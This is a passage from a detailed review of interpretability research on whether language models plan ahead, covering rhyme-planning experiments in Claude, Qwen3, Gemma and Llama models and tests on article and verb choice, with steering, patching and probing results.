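The position of the effective token matters as much as the fact that there is only one. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that an effect at a single token would also fit improvisation if that token came just before the rhyme, because the intervention could then be raising the probability of the next word. In Haiku, the effective token comes before the whole second line.

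Injecting "green" is more informative than suppressing "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the line break, so there is nothing to suppress anywhere else, whereas injecting "green" adds activation at any position. If the "green" feature simply made the model write "green" next, injecting it just before the last word should have worked at least as well as injecting it at the line break. That injection failed, which suggests that the feature works by giving later tokens information to retrieve from the line break.

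That inference depends on the steering strength, which Lindsey and colleagues don't report. In Jacopin's experiments on small open models, the best strength ranged from 1 to 25 depending on the model and dictionary. In one case, replacing the injected feature with another changed the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline probability. A token where steering does nothing at one strength might therefore respond at another strength or to a different feature.

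Jacopin also notes that the published sweep gives no baseline probability and covers only one poem. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat it exactly, because neither Claude 3.5 Haiku nor its 30-million-feature transcoder is public. The sweep is good evidence that the line break matters in this couplet, but it can't show that Haiku always stores its planned rhymes there.

### The test on 25 poems

Lindsey and colleagues also tested the effect on a random sample of 25 poems. When they injected either the "rabbit" or the "green" feature, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If they counted one line per poem for each word, that would be 35 of 50 lines, with a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points.

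The word's position in the line is the important part of this result. A feature that only made the model more likely to mention a rabbit could produce "rabbit" anywhere in the line. When Jacopin injected words at the line break in small open models, the injected word usually became the first word of the new line. Haiku tended to put the word at the end, and often wrote the rest of the line to lead up to it. For example, after a first line about boxes of books, the injected "rabbit" feature led to a line about stories that make pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit". Three of the four "rabbit" lines in the published sample make a comparison with "like a", which fits the path found in the graph for "like".

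But none of the eight steered lines in that sample rhymes, although the model's original second lines all did. A first line ending in "light" is followed by one ending in "green", and "Claude" is paired with "rabbit". The intervention overrode the need to rhyme, which was the reason for planning a last word. This makes the feature's control over the ending more impressive, but the test shows how the model responds to a target that researchers impose, not how it chooses one that rhymes.

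Injection can succeed in a poem where the model would have formed no plan by itself, so the 70% figure doesn't estimate how often Haiku plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated, which is the closest figure to a rate of natural planning. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed some of these features, or that the model may not always plan. The interventions can't distinguish between these explanations, because researchers can't suppress a feature that the transcoder lacks.

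### A rabbit that became a hare

One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare" instead. The first line is about grey clouds and falling rain, and the steered second line is "Soft and slow like a timid hare."

On a strict reading, this line shouldn't count towards the 70%. Lindsey and colleagues may have accepted closely related words, or they may have put the example in the wrong list. The paper doesn't explain it. The true rate for the exact word could therefore be somewhat lower, although one line is weak evidence of how much lower.

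The example also suggests that the feature represents the animal more than the word. The rhyme can't explain the substitution, because "hare" doesn't rhyme with "fall", the last word of the first line. The model seems to have planned something rabbit-like and selected the exact word later.

Representing the animal is not enough to plan the rhyme, since "hare" would not rhyme in the carrot couplet. The features for the "it" rhyme and the "ab" sound may provide the sound, which the "rabbit" feature leaves unspecified. If so, the plan in the original couplet would consist of separate representations of a meaning and a sound, rather than a single stored word.

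### An ordinary feature before its word is due

A "planning feature" here is a feature for a particular word, rather than for planning in general. The "green" feature, for example, is active on the word "green" in many kinds of text, even when it is misspelt. Lindsey and colleagues took it from another poem, where it had the same role as the "rabbit" feature has here. These features are part of a plan because they are active at the line break, before the word is due, and the model uses them to write the line.

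The "green" feature has a role in poems that would not be clear from its label or from a measure of token concentration. A researcher who labelled the feature from its clearest examples would correctly call it "green". A measure of token concentration might well class it as a surface feature, because much of its activity probably falls on one word. Similarly, the "_6 + _9" feature is also active in a list of references, although it looks like a narrow arithmetic feature when only its arithmetic examples are considered.

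Searching for features that separate text about planning from other text would probably miss "green" and "rabbit" too. The planning features that Fang and colleagues steered in reasoning models promoted the words that models use when they write out a plan, but Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't write out a plan in the couplet. The abstract part is the model's use of a word's feature as a target, and no single feature in the graph has to represent that use.

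### The same couplet in a larger Claude

Anthropic has since returned to the carrot couplet with a method that needs no sparse dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards them for reconstructing the original activation.

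They applied this to Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and newer model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the line break, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned a rabbit and also suggested "habit". This is weak evidence by itself, because the copy that writes the descriptions is a capable language model and could infer "rabbit" from an activation that only contained the carrot and the rhyme. The descriptions also include false details, so the researchers look for themes that recur.

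They tested the description by editing it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then turned both versions back into activations. The difference between the two, $\Delta$, gave a direction to add to the model's own activation $h$ at the line break:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The strength $\alpha$ is the length of the added vector relative to the original activation. At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" no longer appeared at the end of the line, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

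Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the steering worked only about half the time. Some lines partly broke down, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". A vector half as long as the activation is a large change, and this one represented mice, houses and cheese together, so it could have changed the subject of the line as well as its target. As with the 25 poems, the new endings don't rhyme with the first line.

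The researchers also replaced the activation at the line break with one reconstructed from the edited description and scaled to the original activation's length. In Opus 4.6, this didn't change the ending. They suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may not preserve it well enough.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when applied at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. This helps check the original result because the method uses no transcoder features and requires no choice of steering strength. However, the test still uses the same couplet, and it replaces everything at that token and layer, so it is stronger evidence that the line break matters than it is for the exact role of the "rabbit" features. The failure in Opus is a reason not to assume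 that larger models store a planned rhyme in the same way.

### From "coming fight" to "morning light"

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, another Anthropic paper, gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the altered line does rhyme. The researchers used a "Jacobian lens", which finds a direction for each token in the vocabulary according to how activations affect what the model writes, either immediately or later. For layer $\ell$, they took a small change to the residual stream $x$ at token $t$ and averaged its effect on the final layer, $L$, at every token $s$ from $t$ onwards:

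$$J_\ell = \underset{s \ge t}{\text{mean}}\; \frac{\partial x^{(L,s)}}{\partial x^{(\ell,t)}}$$

The average covers a thousand prompts. If $u$ is a word's unembedding vector, the word's direction at that layer is $J_\ell^\top u$. Each of the lens's directions belongs to a known token, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to learn its units.

The first line of the couplet was "The soldier marched into the night," and the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight". The researchers swapped the strengths of the "fight" and "light" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, if "fight" had a strength of 3 and "light" had 0.5, the swap would give "fight" 0.5 and "light" 3.

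With the two words swapped, the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "light". The change to an earlier word is the same kind of evidence as the effect on "like" in Haiku. Here the new ending also keeps the rhyme with "night", so the result looks more like a plan the model could have formed by itself.

However, the researchers made the swap at every token, so the example can't show where the model keeps the rhyme. Association alone might explain "morning", because the "light" direction was stronger at the token where the model chose that word, and "morning" and "light" often occur together. Association could also explain part of the first reading, because a soldier marching suggests a fight even without the rhyme. Swapping the words only at the line break would better test whether the model had stored "fight" there and used it to choose "coming".

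## Planning ahead in Qwen3: articles, verbs and couplets

Unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, Alibaba's Qwen3 models are open, so anyone can examine them. Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which also let them see how it changes with size. They first defined planning, because earlier studies had used the word for weaker findings.

### Reading future text from activations

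Several groups have shown that activations contain information about text a model has not yet written. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to recover upcoming tokens from a single activation in GPT-J-6B, an open model. For example, the model follows "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York". They moved the activation at "in" to the end of a short artificial prompt, optimised to bring out such information, and let the model continue. They recovered later tokens with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only how often one token follows another.

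The model also received the correct tokens in between, so in this example it only had to produce "York" after "New". Accuracy on the second token was 95% where the model was at least 90% confident of the first, but 26% where its confidence was below 30%. So much of the future text that researchers can decode is probably easy to predict anyway, such as the rest of a name.

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov (2025) looked for plans for whole paragraphs. The first method saved Llama 3.2 3B's activations at the blank line before a new paragraph, then inserted them at a blank line with no text before it. The model wrote a paragraph in a similar field to the original in 52.5% of cases, compared with 5.0% without the saved activations. A second method, which used a separate network to turn the activations into text, reached 83.2%. Overall, the two methods were about as good as showing the model the first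 five tokens of the real paragraph. In Gemma 2 9B, tokens before the blank line contained very little information about the next paragraph. Pochinkov considered the evidence for explicit planning weak, and the later paper, also titled *ParaScopes* (2025), leaves that question aside and examines only what a decoder can recover.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, went further and treated successful decoding as planning. They trained probes on activations from the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes predicted six properties of the response better than chance, including its length, the animal in a story and the answer to a multiple-choice question.

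A probe may learn to work out the answer by itself, so Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, used a measure that doesn't need one. They trained small transformers and compressed groups of activations into a limited set of codes. They then computed the mutual information between the code $A$ for the prompt and the code $B$ for a later token:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

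This is zero if knowing $A$ tells us nothing about $B$. It fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens in a model trained on an artificial grammar, but stayed high in models trained to find paths through a graph. For short paths, the prompt's code contained more information about the second intermediate step than about the first, as one might expect if the model worked backwards from the goal.

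Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use these figures only for comparisons, not as a direct measure of planning. Mutual information, like a probe, shows an association. Hanna and Ameisen's example of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 applies here too. If the starting number varies, it determines all the others, so early and late states share a lot of information even though the model never has to choose one number to prepare for another.

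### Two causal conditions

Hanna and Ameisen therefore define planning by what a representation causes. Suppose a model has read $n$ tokens and has a representation of some later word or concept, $t$. It is planning for $t$ if this representation meets two conditions:

1. **Forward planning:** it causes the model to write $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k > 1$.
2. **Backward planning:** it causes the model to write a context that licenses $t$, meaning one that prepares for it.

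The next token is at position $n+1$, so the first condition excludes representations that only promote the next word. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the second condition with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it processes "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later, which would satisfy the first condition. But a model can write "is" without representing which city is the capital, so the "Austin" representation probably doesn't cause the "is", and the second condition isn't met.

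*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar pair of criteria, but requires only that a feature for the later word influence the tokens before it. Hanna and Ameisen also require those tokens to fit the later word. This stricter requirement matters in their couplet experiments, where steering changed the words of a line without making them fit its new ending.

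They also tested whether models use the information that Dong and colleagues' animal probes detect. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. In Llama 3 8B, a probe predicted which of four animals would appear with an F1 score of 0.6–0.7, similar to the original result. They then replaced all activations at the prompt's last token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to that animal in under 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change.

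The probe may have relied on the setting of the story, which could make some animals more likely than others before the model has chosen one. A model could also store its choice at several tokens, and this test would miss that. But the stories showed little sign of preparation either. In one, "a small, curious fox" ran into a garage, but that description would fit many other animals.

### Preparing information for later tokens

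Models can also prepare for later tokens without choosing words to suit a goal. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, compared two reasons why an activation might contain information useful for later tokens. In "pre-caching", the model computes something because it will help with a later token, even though it doesn't help with the next one. In "breadcrumbs", the information that helps with the next token also happens to help later.

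Ordinary training can encourage pre-caching because the loss at one token also depends on computations at earlier tokens. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the model's weights as it uses them at position $i$, the training gradient is

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the immediate prediction, and those with $j > i$ reward preparation for later predictions. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without the $j > i$ terms and measured how much worse they performed.

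On an artificial task that required storing calculations in advance, ordinary transformers did well, but myopic ones did little better than always answering zero. The difference was much smaller on natural text. GPT-2 (124 million parameters) had a loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that couldn't use earlier tokens at all. So at this size, most of the benefit of earlier text didn't depend on pre-caching. The difference grew with size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

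Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with losses of 2.53 and 3.29. Myopic models still learned simple grammar about as well. In Gemma 2 2B, they estimated how far each SAE feature serves later tokens by removing it at position $i$ and measuring the change $d_j$ in the model's prediction at each later position $j$:

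$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

Rofin and colleagues also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places ahead. Features with a high $Q$, which mainly affect later tokens, contributed less to this map than features with a low $Q$. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But the map was trained on a broad sample of text, so the evidence is about typical text. A few features that matter only at the end of a line of verse would hardly affect the map.

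Pre-caching and backward planning can also occur separately. A model may store a fact for use 20 tokens later without changing the words in between. And when a model has to choose between "a" and "an", working out the noun first helps it predict the next token, so even myopic training would reward doing so.

### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen used this choice of article for their first experiment. Each prompt describes a profession or an object and stops just before the article, as in "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected noun is "accountant", so the next token should be "an". Of the 458 prompts, 353 need "a" and 105 need "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. One completed example before each prompt shows the model the format.

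All the models predicted "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always predicted "a", so their recall of "an" was zero. Recall of "an" rose through the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and passed 80% at 14 billion. When given the correct article, models above 4 billion parameters wrote the intended noun more than 80% of the time, and smaller ones did moderately well, so ignorance of the nouns doesn't explain most of the low recall of "an".

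The researchers built attribution graphs from transcoders with 163,840 features per layer to see how the 14-billion-parameter model produces "an". In the example, the description activates features for "accountant" at the word "is". These activate features that promote "accountant" or its opening letters, "acc", which in turn activate features that promote "an". As in Haiku, the planning features seem to be ordinary word features.

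The researchers then selected planning features automatically for every prompt. A feature qualified if it was active at the last token and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of its ten most activating texts. They made two changes to these features:

- In prompts that a model had answered correctly, they set the features to zero. This lowered the probability of "an" where "an" was right.
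- In prompts that a model had answered wrongly, they multiplied the features by five. This greatly raised the probability of "an" where it was needed, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

Neither change had much effect on prompts that needed "a". The models seem to write "a" by default and use the noun mainly when they need a different article. Multiplying the same number of random features didn't help, though zeroing them occasionally did harm.

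Random features are a fairly easy control, because many of them probably have nothing to do with any noun. A more demanding test is to replace the features for one noun with those for another and check whether the grammar changes to match. Hanna and Ameisen did this in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". They swapped planning features between ten prompts that needed different measure words. The output changed to the other prompt's measure word in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and up to 52.2% in larger ones. Ten prompts are very few, but the result is more specific than a change in the probability of "an", because the new word had to match the new noun.

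The number of active planning features may explain why the middle-sized models are inconsistent. On prompts that needed "an", the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had many such features active when they succeeded and far fewer when they failed. The 14-billion-parameter model had many whether it succeeded or failed, and the two smallest models had few either way. The middle-sized models therefore seem to fail partly because they don't represent the noun early or strongly enough.

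### Two simpler explanations

The "accountant" features might promote "an" directly, without any further step. If a feature has activation $a$ and decoder direction $d$, and $u$ stands for a token's unembedding vector, then its direct push towards "an" over "a" is

$$a\; d \cdot (u_{\text{an}} - u_{\text{a}})$$

leaving aside the model's final rescaling. Other features could promote both articles, and this push would only have to tip the balance. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features again but froze all the other features, so that only direct effects remained. Zeroing now did much less damage, and multiplying by five did harm as often as good. Most of the influence evidently passes through later features, such as the ones that promote "an". Steering gave the same impression. When they amplified these planning features in children's stories, the models often wrote the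 planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it.

The other explanation is harder to rule out. A model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit that takes several tokens. Writing "an" would then involve no more planning than writing the first half of a long word.

Hanna and Ameisen reply with a task in which this is less plausible. A typical prompt is "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there", and the model has to choose between "is" and "are" before it gives the number. The number comes from a subtraction, so a memorised phrase like "is 1 cat" can't supply the answer by itself. All five models could predict "are". On prompts that needed "is", the two smallest failed, the 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance, and the two largest were always right. Zeroing or multiplying the features for the number again affected only the "is" cases.

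This weakens the objection, but a feature for "1" could still trigger "there is 1" as a familiar pattern. Direct effects were also somewhat stronger here than in the article task. The smaller models provide better evidence that the verb and the number are separate, since they did the subtraction correctly and still wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog". The two are more closely linked in the 14-billion-parameter model, which tended to continue with "1" if the researchers supplied "is" when several animals remained.

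The same approach largely failed in Spanish, where the models had to choose "el" or "la" before a noun. Recall of "la" never exceeded 60%, and changing the planning features had little effect, mainly because few were active. The active ones often responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Even where the experiments succeeded, the planned word came immediately after the word it influenced, which is the shortest distance the definition allows.

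### Rhyme without preparation

Couplets test planning over a longer distance. In Haiku, features for a rhyming word influenced the middle of the line as well as its end. To look for this in Qwen3, Hanna and Ameisen had the 32-billion-parameter model write 985 first lines on 43 topics, then had each smaller model add a second line. They checked the rhymes with a pronouncing dictionary. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, and at least matched the vowel about 80% of the time.

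One of the first lines was "Fury burns where calm once stayed," which the model followed with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The attribution graph suggests this sequence:

1. At "stayed", features for the end of a line of poetry and for the sound "-ayed" become active.
2. The model begins the second line with little influence from the rhyme.
3. About halfway through the second line, "near the end of a line" features become active and draw attention back to "stayed".
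4. Attention brings the rhyme features into the second line, where they eventually promote "laid".

Interventions support this account. When the researchers multiplied the "near the end of a line" features by five early in the second line, every model except the smallest rhymed more than two tokens too soon. When they multiplied the same features by −5, those models rhymed less than 20% of the time, although the test included only couplets that had rhymed before the intervention. The lines remained fluent, so the intervention hadn't simply broken the models.

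The test for planning was to change the rhyme features at the end of the first line, multiplying the original rhyme's features by −3 and adding another couplet's rhyme features at seven times their usual activation. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is fairly high given that it rhymed only about 60% of the time without steering.

Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning, because a representation at the end of the first line determines the rhyme at the end of the second. But it is a weak case of planning, since the rhyme features represent the sound of a word the model has already read, and a model that improvised would also have to look up that sound when it needed a rhyme. In Haiku, by contrast, the features represented candidate words the model had not yet written.

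The steering also changed the words before the rhyme. In the two larger models, the steered line departed from the original sooner than an unsteered, randomly sampled line did. To test whether the new words made the new rhyme easier to produce, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the steered line, then had the model finish each one while steering it towards that rhyme. If they did, the model should have produced the rhyme more often when finishing the steered line, but its success rate was about the same for both.

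Without steering, the models finished the steered lines with the original rhyme almost 60% of the time. They did so nearly 100% of the time for the original lines, but that figure is inflated because the experiment used only couplets that had originally rhymed. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models showed small differences in the direction that backward planning predicts.

This test may underestimate preparation, because a rhyme sound leaves many possible endings. A line can end in some "-ayed" word without special preparation, but a line about hunger needs something like a comparison before it can end in "rabbit". Steering Qwen3 towards a single word would be closer to the Haiku experiment. Even so, the result shows that changed wording isn't enough to establish backward planning. *What's the plan?* reports that steering can also change the rhyme in many other models.

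### Steering towards a word in prose

A minority of the couplet graphs did contain features for a particular word before the model wrote it. For example, a feature that promotes "night" was active before the phrase "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen amplified such features to three, five and seven times their original activation while the models continued short fragments of children's stories, where there was no rhyme to plan for.

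The researchers checked whether each continuation contained the word, whether the text was coherent up to that point, and whether the model had adapted the preceding words to suit the word. Claude 4 Sonnet judged coherence, agreeing with human annotations in about 80% of cases. The researchers judged adaptation themselves in a sample of 100 outputs per model, because they found Claude's answers unreliable.

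In one story, Mia sees a cat. Without steering, she starts to follow it, but with the "night" feature amplified, she sees "a cat in the night". Steering towards "dream" often led to "recurring dream" or "American dream". Larger models wrote the chosen word more often, and more of their coherent continuations also adapted the context. But even at 14 billion parameters, only about 10% of outputs included the chosen word, were coherent and adapted the context.

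"In the night" and "American dream" are stock phrases, so the explanation that a phrase works as one unit is stronger here than for "is 1". Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the features promote short phrases ending in the chosen word, but they say they are highly uncertain. Promoting a phrase would still meet both conditions, since the feature changes the earlier words to suit the later one. But the model would then be planning only a word or two ahead, rather than a whole sentence.

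### Why larger models might plan more

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard for a model to learn. The model has to represent a later word and also learn how that word constrains the words before it, which differs from task to task. A feature that promotes "an", for example, doesn't help lead up to a rhyme. They expect models to learn simpler ways of reducing their loss first, then develop planning mechanisms one at a time, starting with common and easy cases. Larger models have the capacity for more of these mechanisms. This explanation fits the order of the results, with articles and verbs before couplets and forward planning before backward planning, but the experiments don't test it directly.

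Ordinary training may also do little to encourage planning. During training, a model always receives the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else, which is called teacher forcing. If the model predicts "a" when the text has "an", the mistake raises the loss on that one token, but the model then receives the correct "an" and can still predict "accountant". When it generates text by itself, it has to continue from its own "a".

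*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses paths through a graph to demonstrate the problem. The first step requires looking ahead to see which path leads to the goal. During training, the model is given the correct earlier steps, so it can predict each later step by following the path from the one before. It learns this shortcut and gets most tokens right, which leaves too little training signal for it to learn the first step. Models trained without access to the correct earlier steps did learn the first step.

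Teacher forcing doesn't always prevent this kind of learning. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained their path-finding models on next-token prediction, and the models found complete short paths with 92% accuracy and longer ones with 60%. The two results don't contradict each other, because the graphs were different.

Hanna and Ameisen propose that reinforcement learning on a model's own output would create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its earlier choices. Their comparison of Qwen3 models before and after instruction training is inconclusive. The models were slightly better at choosing "an" before this training but much better at choosing "is" after it, perhaps because the training emphasised mathematics. A better test would train the same model on the same task with and without learning from its own output, then compare how its planning features affect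 the words before the goal.

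## Where rhyme information sits in open models, and whether it is used

While a model writes the second line of a couplet, the word it has to rhyme with is still in the text. The model can attend to that word at any point, so it can rhyme without having stored anything at the line break. Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to store candidate rhyme words at the line break anyway, but Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of this in Qwen3.

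Four other studies of open models seem to contradict each other. Maar, Paperno and colleagues, in *What's the plan?*, call planning universal in models with a billion parameters or more. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that only one of 14 models used rhyme information at the line break. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues concluded that Gemma 2 2B improvises a couplet but plans some of its code. Jacopin found no plan at the line break in four small models. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in where each group intervened and what it counted as a plan.

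### Steering at the cue word

Maar and colleagues wanted a test that needed no transcoder, so they could run it on many models. They tested 23 versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, nearly all of them both before and after instruction training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ing" or "-ight". The researchers used 85 lines from each family to compute steering vectors and the other 20 for testing.

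To steer from "-ing" to "-ight", they averaged the activations at one token and layer over the first lines in each family, then took the difference:

$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar{x}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{-ing}}\big)$$

They added $s$ at a single token, either the cue word or the line break, and let the model write the second line. For each model and pair of families, they kept the layer and token that worked best.

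Steering at the cue word worked in every model, usually in the early layers. With steering, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the correct one without it. The main exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed worst to begin with.

The result that Maar and colleagues count as forward planning is weak evidence for it, as is the rhyme steering in Qwen3. Making the activation at "wing" more like the one at the end of an "-ight" line is much like changing the word itself, and a model that doesn't plan ahead would also follow the new sound.

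### Finishing a line without its couplet

The regeneration metric gives better evidence of preparation. After the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers remove the first line and the word "trick", then have the model finish "And stood for years, enduring every". If the earlier words set up the rhyme, the new last word should belong to the "-ick" family more often than chance, even though "brick" is no longer in the prompt. Every model scored above chance, measured as how often the new word falls into one of the other families.

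The same test works on steered lines. When the researchers steered the brick couplet towards "-ain", the model tended to end the line with "sun and rain". A reader can guess "rain" from "enduring sun and" without seeing the first line. Across the models, steered lines led back to the new rhyme family almost as often as unsteered lines led back to the original one. Steering had therefore changed the words before the rhyme so that they fit the new ending.

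Hanna and Ameisen found almost no such effect in Qwen3, but in their test the model still had the first line in its context and was still being steered while it finished the second. The first line and the steering both push the model towards a rhyme whatever words precede it in the second line, so they could easily hide a modest amount of preparation. The regeneration test removes both, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

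The steering vector may carry meaning as well as sound, because lines that end in "night", "light" or "bright" often share a subject as well as a rhyme. In one couplet about freedom and a bird's wing, steering towards "-ight" replaced "where true joy will sing" with "bathed in a golden light". Steering towards light as a subject could have produced the same change. The researchers balanced the last words in their training lines, which should reduce this problem but can't remove it.

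The preparation may also start late. "Sun and rain" is a stock phrase, so choosing "sun" commits the model to "rain" only two words before the rhyme. Steering had an earlier effect in one Gemma 3 27B couplet, where it changed the most likely word after the opening "Now" from "it" to "all", though that change doesn't necessarily help the rhyme.

The claim that planning is universal also rests on questions with one-word answers. In all 23 models, steering from "an eye" towards "a heart" at the end of the question made "a" more common and "an" less common, although it produced the intended noun far less often than a question that asked for it directly. In a smaller test, Gemma 3 27B was given a prompt in which 4 of 7 keys were lost. Steering at the question mark made it write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%, instead of "are 3". When the researchers supplied "is" without steering, the model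 never continued with "1", so the steering must have affected the number directly, not only through the verb.

These results support the modest claim that, even in small models, a coming rhyme or answer affects the words before it. They don't show that small models store a chosen word at the line break.

### Two Gemma models that use the line break

Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, where it worked slightly less well than steering at the cue word. Maar and colleagues suggest that some information passes from the cue word to the second line without going through the line break.

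In an attention-blocking test on Gemma 3 27B, the model rhymed poorly when the second line could attend to neither the cue word nor the line break. With only one of the two blocked, it still rhymed and prepared for the rhyme well, though its regeneration score was highest with both available. The line break is therefore useful to this model but not necessary.

In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads carry much of the information. The researchers ran the model without steering but gave these two heads the outputs they had produced under steering. In the brick couplet, this raised the logit of "sun" relative to "every" from −2.6 to 4.61, compared with 5.48 under full steering:

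$$\frac{4.61 - (-2.6)}{5.48 - (-2.6)} \approx 89\%$$

Across four couplets, the two heads recovered 59–93% of the effect. They attend to the cue word and the line break throughout the second line, but they mostly influence the output near the end of that line. MLPs in later layers then turn this information into particular words.

A sparse feature from a layer 20 SAE in the same model behaves much like an abstract rhyme feature. It is active on words that rhyme with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with this rhyme, it was also systematically active at the line break after the first line, but not at the one after the second, when no rhyme was due. Both line breaks are the same token, so the token can't explain the difference. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the rhyming words but not at the line break, and steering at the line break doesn't work in that model.

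The researchers also steered with the Gemma feature, adding its decoder direction at the line break and subtracting that of a feature for words rhyming with "deep". For a first line ending in "weep", 832 of 1,000 continuations then ended in the "-ight" sound. This is only one prompt, but it shows an interpretable feature having a causal effect on the rhyme when steered at the line break.

### Decoding a rhyme that the model does not use

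Ma and Rui looked at the line break in 14 Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line, using 1,000 couplets for training and 200 for testing. Each model wrote its own second lines.

The probes did much better on activations from the line break than on those from the words after it. The last word came about eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency.

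Ma and Rui measured how much more accurate a probe was at the line break than at the first word of the second line. In Gemma 3, this advantage rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, it wasn't clearly different from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters, but it was positive in the largest model of each family. So larger models have more rhyme information at the line break, but this may still be a by-product of attention to the cue word that nothing later in the model uses.

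Ma and Rui tested this with activation patching. They used five pairs of prompts, and the first lines in each pair differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They ran the "fright" prompt with an activation from the "fear" prompt and checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear". The other pairs used "doom" and "dread", "bliss" and "joy", "dark" and "night", and "grief" and "pain". Because the words in each pair have similar meanings, a shift in topic is a less likely explanation here than in the steering experiments.

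The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when every layer was patched at one token. Each figure comes from 100 generated lines.

| Model | Cue word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

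Only Gemma 3 27B responded strongly to a change at the line break. Its two figures can add up to more than 100% because changing the cue word in every layer also changes the information that passes from that word to the line break.

Patching one layer at a time shows that the cue word determines the rhyme in the early layers of Gemma 3 27B. Around layer 30 of 62, its effect drops sharply and the effect of the line break rises, to a peak of 63% at layer 33. That figure is a rough estimate, because it comes from only five pairs, whose individual results ranged from 40% to 90%. When Ma and Rui inserted activations from an unrelated sentence, or zeros, at the cue word in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, the models produced almost no new rhymes, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the patch's effect.

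The most important result in this study is that probes can decode rhyme information that a model barely uses. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B have information about the rhyme at the line break, but replacing everything at that token hardly affects how they rhyme. With probes alone, a researcher would have reported planning in all three families.

### Five heads that copy the rhyme

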